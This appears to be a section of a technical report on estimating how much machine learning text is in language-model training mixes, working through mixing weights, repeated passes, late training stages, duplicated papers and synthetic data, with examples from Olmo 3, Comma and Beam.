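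## Combining the sources into a share of a whole training mix

The formula from the first section turns the estimates for each source into a share of the whole training mix. For any number of sources, it is:

total share = sum over all sources of (mixing weight × machine learning share of the source)

The weights must add up to 100%, and both factors must refer to tokens. Here is an example with invented round numbers:

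| Source | Mixing weight | Machine learning share | Contribution to the total | Tokens in a 10-trillion-token run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% | 45 billion |
| Code | 8% | 5% | 0.40% | 40 billion |
| arXiv | 2% | 35% | 0.70% | 70 billion |
| Total | 100% | | 1.55% | 155 billion |

arXiv contributes the most machine learning text even though it supplies only 2% of the tokens.

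The invented shares for arXiv and GitHub are well above the earlier estimates. A share of 35% is about right for papers posted to arXiv in 2025, but the central estimates are 16% for the whole archive and 1.6% for GitHub code. The web share has not been measured and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. The next table uses 1% as the middle value for the web and the same weights as before. If machine learning content made up 0.5% of unfiltered web text, its share would be roughly 1% after the DCLM quality filter.

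| Source | Mixing weight | Machine learning share (low, central, high) | Contribution (low, central, high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 90% | 0.2%, 1.0%, 2.0% | 0.18%, 0.90%, 1.80% |
| Code | 8% | 0.9%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 0.07%, 0.13%, 0.22% |
| arXiv | 2% | 11%, 16%, 24% | 0.22%, 0.32%, 0.48% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.5%, 1.3%, 2.5% |

The web contributes two thirds of the central total and most of the uncertainty. Moving the web share from its low to its high value changes the total by 1.62 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for arXiv and 0.15 for code. A perfect count of arXiv would remove only about an eighth of the range, so labelling web passages is the best use of a week's work on the estimate.

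### Weights from published recipes

Mixing weights have changed a lot since the early open recipes. In the Pile, from 2020, arXiv supplied about 9% of the text and GitHub about 8%. Meta's first Llama models, from 2023, drew 82% of their tokens from web crawls, 4.5% from GitHub and 2.5% from arXiv. By then training runs had passed a trillion tokens, and arXiv didn't have enough text to supply about 9% of them.

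Recent developers have weighted their data sources very differently. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the mixture weights for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, and Marin, an open project at Stanford. The other rows below come from the developers' own reports: *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) from the Korean company SK Telecom, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, and the Common Pile paper, for which Kandpal and colleagues trained a model called Comma.

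| Mix | Web | Code | Papers and other science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marin, first phase | 92.6% | 6.1% | – |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% | – |
| Olmo 3, main stage | 76.1% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| A.X K1, first stage | 53.4% | 17.1% | 0.7% |
| Beam | 40.0% | 35.5% | 23.9% |
| Comma, main stage | 8.7% | 13.0% | 34.4% |

(Beam's code and science categories include web pages on those subjects. The rows don't add up to 100% because some mixes have further sources, such as encyclopedias and forums.)

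Olmo 3 is the best model for calculating an example total, because its developers released the training data and published detailed mixture weights. Its main training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens. The machine learning shares in the next table are illustrative. Those for academic PDFs are based on the earlier counts of AI papers across all of science. Those for arXiv are lower than the shares given earlier because Olmo 3's copy of arXiv ends in April 2023, when machine learning made up about 11% of the archive, according to the earlier interpolation.

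| Source | Mixing weight | Machine learning share (low, central, high) | Contribution (low, central, high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages, including maths pages and Wikipedia | 78.7% | 0.2%, 1.0%, 2.0% | 0.16%, 0.79%, 1.57% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 2%, 3%, 7% | 0.27%, 0.41%, 0.95% |
| GitHub code | 6.9% | 0.9%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 0.06%, 0.11%, 0.19% |
| arXiv | 0.9% | 8%, 11%, 16% | 0.07%, 0.09%, 0.14% |
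| Total | 100% | | 0.6%, 1.4%, 2.9% |

The central estimate is 83 billion tokens of machine learning text, with a range of 33 to 169 billion. arXiv contributes the least. The PDFs, which come from a crawl of academic sites, supply about four times as much as arXiv because there are so many of them. The true total may be higher than the central estimate because the Olmo team gave much more weight to science and software topics within the web pages, and to Python within the code.

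Papers contribute more machine learning content to Comma than web pages do. More than a quarter of Comma's tokens come from peS2o, the collection of open-access papers. Kandpal and colleagues list about 462,000 computer science papers among the 6.25 million they kept from it, or 7.4%. Applying Stanford HAI's ratios gives a machine learning share of about 2.3%, so peS2o adds 0.63 percentage points to the total. arXiv's full texts add another 0.47 points if 16% of them are about machine learning, but that share is uncertain because only about one arXiv paper in eight had a suitable licence. Web pages add 0.09 points if 1% of their content is about machine learning.

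Beam needs different shares because Reflection's classifiers moved pages about mathematics, code and science out of the web pool before any other filtering. The remaining "English web" category should therefore contain much less machine learning text than an ordinary crawl, and the science category should contain more. With invented shares of 0.3% for the remaining web pages, 1.6% for code and 3% for science, the total is 1.4%, the same as for Olmo 3, but code and science contribute more than 90% of it. Reusing the 1% web share here would count some pages twice, once as web and once as science or code.

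### Repeated sources

Developers often train on their favourite sources several times and skip part of the rest. A source's mixing weight includes these repeats:

mixing weight = unique tokens in the source × average number of passes ÷ all training tokens

The figures for Olmo 3 show how much this matters (the passes and pool shares are derived):

| Source | Unique tokens available | Average passes | Share of the available pool | Mixing weight |
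| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl pages | 8.14 trillion | 0.55 | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 0.83 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 3.0 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34 billion | 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv | 21 billion | 2.4 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Using the pool shares as weights would underestimate arXiv's weight almost fourfold. The gap is even larger for the Common Pile. Code makes up 63% of the raw collection by size and academic papers 5%, but Comma's main training stage was 13% code and 34% papers. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out most of the code and repeated peS2o and arXiv six times.

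Repeating a whole training mix doesn't change its share of machine learning text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, was trained on its mix once and the 32-billion-parameter version one and a half times. The larger model was trained on more machine learning text, but that text should make up about the same share of the total.

Repetition can also be uneven within a source. The Olmo team sorted web pages by quality within each topic and allowed the best ones up to seven passes, while dropping the worst. Reflection kept the top nine of twenty quality tiers of English web text and repeated the best pages about twice. The share of a subject after this step is:

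share in training = share in the pool × (average passes for pages on the subject ÷ average passes for all pages)

Pages in Olmo 3's web pool get 0.55 passes on average during training. If machine learning pages made up 0.5% of the pool and averaged 1.5 passes, they would make up about 1.4% of the web data used in training. A sample from the pool would not show this increase.

Developers can repeat a small source to increase its share of the mix, but each extra pass brings less benefit, so the Olmo team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. All of arXiv contains roughly 7 billion tokens of machine learning text by the earlier central estimate. Seven passes would give 49 billion tokens, or 0.5% of a 10-trillion-token run. The first example in this section assumed 70 billion, which would take ten passes. In a 23.8-trillion-token run like Beam's, seven passes would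 contribute only 0.2%. As training runs grow, arXiv's share shrinks unless developers accept more repetition.

### Late training stages

Many developers change the mix near the end of pretraining to improve particular skills. Each stage has its own source weights, so a source's overall weight is the average of its weights across stages, weighted by the number of tokens in each stage.

Late training stages are usually described as containing more science and code, which is mostly true for code. Code rises from 6.9% of Olmo 3's main stage to 20% of its midtraining stage, where half of the code is synthetic Python. In A.X K1, code rises from 17.1% in the first stage to 29.4% in the second, then falls to 25.5% in the third.

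The pattern is less clear for papers. PDFs fall from 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix to 5% of its midtraining mix, where arXiv no longer appears as a separate source. In A.X K1, academic literature rises from 0.7% to 7.2% and then falls to 3.9%, while a separate category for science and engineering keeps growing. Kandpal and colleagues more than doubled arXiv's weight in Comma's final stage, from 2.9% to 6.5%, but cut peS2o from 27.4% to 12.2%. Tice and colleagues' blocklist for text about AI flagged a slightly smaller share of their midtraining data than of their pretraining data. So a late stage doesn't necessarily have a higher machine learning share.

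Midtraining usually has little effect on the overall share. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. Even if 5% of that text were about machine learning, the overall share would rise only from 1.40% to 1.46%.

This text may matter more than its share of tokens suggests. Developers save what they consider their best data for the end of training, and the Olmo team reports that this short stage improved all its target skills. An analyst who cares about research ability should therefore report the last stages separately.

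The web text in a late stage also needs its own sample. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on SK Telecom's next model, describes a first stage with 3.68 trillion unique tokens of English web text and a second with only 0.22 trillion. For the second stage, the team raised the quality thresholds, began scoring difficulty, and sorted pages into 14 academic and professional fields. The machine learning share of the first stage's web text would therefore be a poor estimate of the share in the second.

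### Text that appears in more than one source

A training mix may contain a paper's abstract page or HTML version from Common Crawl, in addition to its typesetting source and PDF. Common Crawl also includes GitHub pages and sites that copy them.

Every copy counts toward the share of training tokens, so the formula needs no correction as long as each share is measured on the version of the source that the developer used. For example, the estimate would be wrong if the web share came from a crawl that includes GitHub pages but the developer had removed those pages from the mix.

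If the aim is instead to know how much distinct machine learning text exists, the analyst has to remove the copies:

distinct text = web + papers + code − extra copies of text found in more than one source

Open training mixes probably contain many papers in more than one source. OLMo 2's mix has arXiv and peS2o as separate sources, although both contain scientific papers. Olmo 3 uses PDFs instead of peS2o, but its crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, so it must have collected many papers that are also in the arXiv portion.

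Even a search for near-duplicates can miss two versions of the same paper. Kandpal and colleagues rightly searched for duplicates across all their sources at once, and treated two documents as copies if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words or similar units). Suppose two versions of a paper differ in one word out of every 100, scattered at random. A run of 20 words then has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of being the same in both, which is below the 90% threshold, so the test would treat them as different documents. Formulas, page headers and words hyphenated across lines could easily cause that many differences between a paper's typesetting source and its PDF.

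For an estimate, it is enough to remove the overlap from a labelled sample:

1. Record the web address of every web passage labelled as machine learning.
2. Set aside those from arXiv, GitHub and known mirrors, and check whether the same paper or file is in the other portions of the mix. Titles, DOIs and arXiv numbers identify papers. For code, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) identifies exact copies. Reflection used Git's own hashes to remove them.
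3. Search for the remaining passages by title or by a distinctive sentence, because people also post papers on their own websites.
4. Keep one version, such as the arXiv source, and subtract the others from the web total.

If 14 of 95 machine learning passages turned out to be copies, for example, a web share of 1.0% would fall to about 0.85%.

Correcting for arXiv and GitHub text that also appears among the web pages can't make a very large difference in a mix like Olmo 3's. Its arXiv portion has about 2.4 billion distinct tokens of machine learning text, assuming an 11% share, and its GitHub portion has about 2.2 billion, assuming 1.6%. If the web pages included one full copy of all this text, it would make up about a tenth of the 47 billion machine learning tokens that the web supplies in the central estimate, much less than the uncertainty in the web share.

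### What stays unknown for closed models

For a closed model, outsiders know neither the weights nor the contents of some sources. Even fairly open reports leave gaps. Reflection published Beam's weights, but part of its web data came from third-party providers, so nobody else can sample the same pages.

An analyst can still put useful limits on the share of machine learning content when only part of a mix is known. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of which about 70% comes from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia releases publicly. Most of the rest is in-house. Suppose an analyst measured that machine learning content made up 1% of the Nemotron part, and assumed it made up between 0% and 5% of the other 30%. Its share of the whole corpus would then be between 0.7% and 2.2%. The same measurement would help with other models, such as A.X K2, whose largest source of English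 web text is also Nemotron.

Knowing that a developer uses a dataset isn't enough to estimate the dataset's share of the training mix. Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe an open collection of about 2 trillion tokens and say that Anthropic has used it. That doesn't reveal which parts Anthropic used, for what purpose, or with what weight.

Licensed books and journals probably don't change the overall share much. If a developer bought 500 billion tokens of general scientific journals and 3% of the text was about machine learning, that would add 15 billion tokens, or 0.15% of a 10-trillion-token run. Licensed computing textbooks could contain a higher share but would add far less text. Novels and histories would slightly lower the overall share.

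Private code could be far more relevant than its size suggests. A laboratory with 10 million lines of its own training code would have about 100 million tokens, at ten tokens per line. That is 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training run, too little to affect any estimate of the share. But the code could include methods that no public paper or repository describes. It would matter more than a billion tokens of beginners' tutorials to a developer who wanted to limit a model's research ability.

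Synthetic text is the largest unknown by volume. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated by the data company DatologyAI. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, roughly 1 trillion were multilingual text and 800 billion were code. A rewritten tutorial on neural networks is still about neural networks, so a reasonable first guess is that synthetic web text has the same machine learning share as the pages it came from.

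That guess is wrong if some subjects get more rewrites than others. Suppose 1% of the source text is about machine learning, and a developer makes five rewrites of each of those pages but only two of every other page. If the rewrites are the same length as the originals, machine learning makes up 5 ÷ (5 + 198), or about 2.5%, of the synthetic text. DatologyAI shifted the mix towards code, mathematics and science as training went on, so machine learning's share may well have risen, but an outsider can't calculate by how much without samples of the text.

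Synthetic text also makes labelling harder. A generated record of an agent fixing a bug in PyTorch could count as research-level ML content, but a similar record for a shopping site would not. If a developer reports only the total for "agentic data", outsiders can't separate the two.

### Judging someone else's estimate

Six questions are enough to find most of the problems in a published figure:

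1. What does it count as machine learning? A figure that combines research papers with chatbot news can't answer a question about research ability.
2. What is the unit? In Common Corpus, code makes up 39% of the documents, 7% of the words and 14% of the tokens (all derived). Weights from one report may also not match corpus sizes from another if the two used different tokenizers.
3. Which version of the corpus does it describe? *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* lists Olmo 3 as 76.9% web text and 12.6% PDFs. Those are the figures for a 150-billion-token test mix. The main training mix had 76.1% and 13.6%. The difference is harmless here, but confusing the pool with the mix would not be.
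4. Did anyone correct for labelling errors using random passages from the same corpus? For a rare subject, an uncorrected classifier can easily double or triple the share.
5. Where do the weights come from? They should be shares of training tokens, with repeats and late stages included, and they should add up to 100%. Multiplying a weight by the length of the run and dividing by the unique tokens in the source gives the number of passes. If the answer is 20, the weight is probably wrong.
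6. How wide is the interval, and does it include the error in the web share? A figure such as 1.55% looks precise, but in the three-source example with realistic ranges, the web share alone could move the total by about 0.8 points in either direction.
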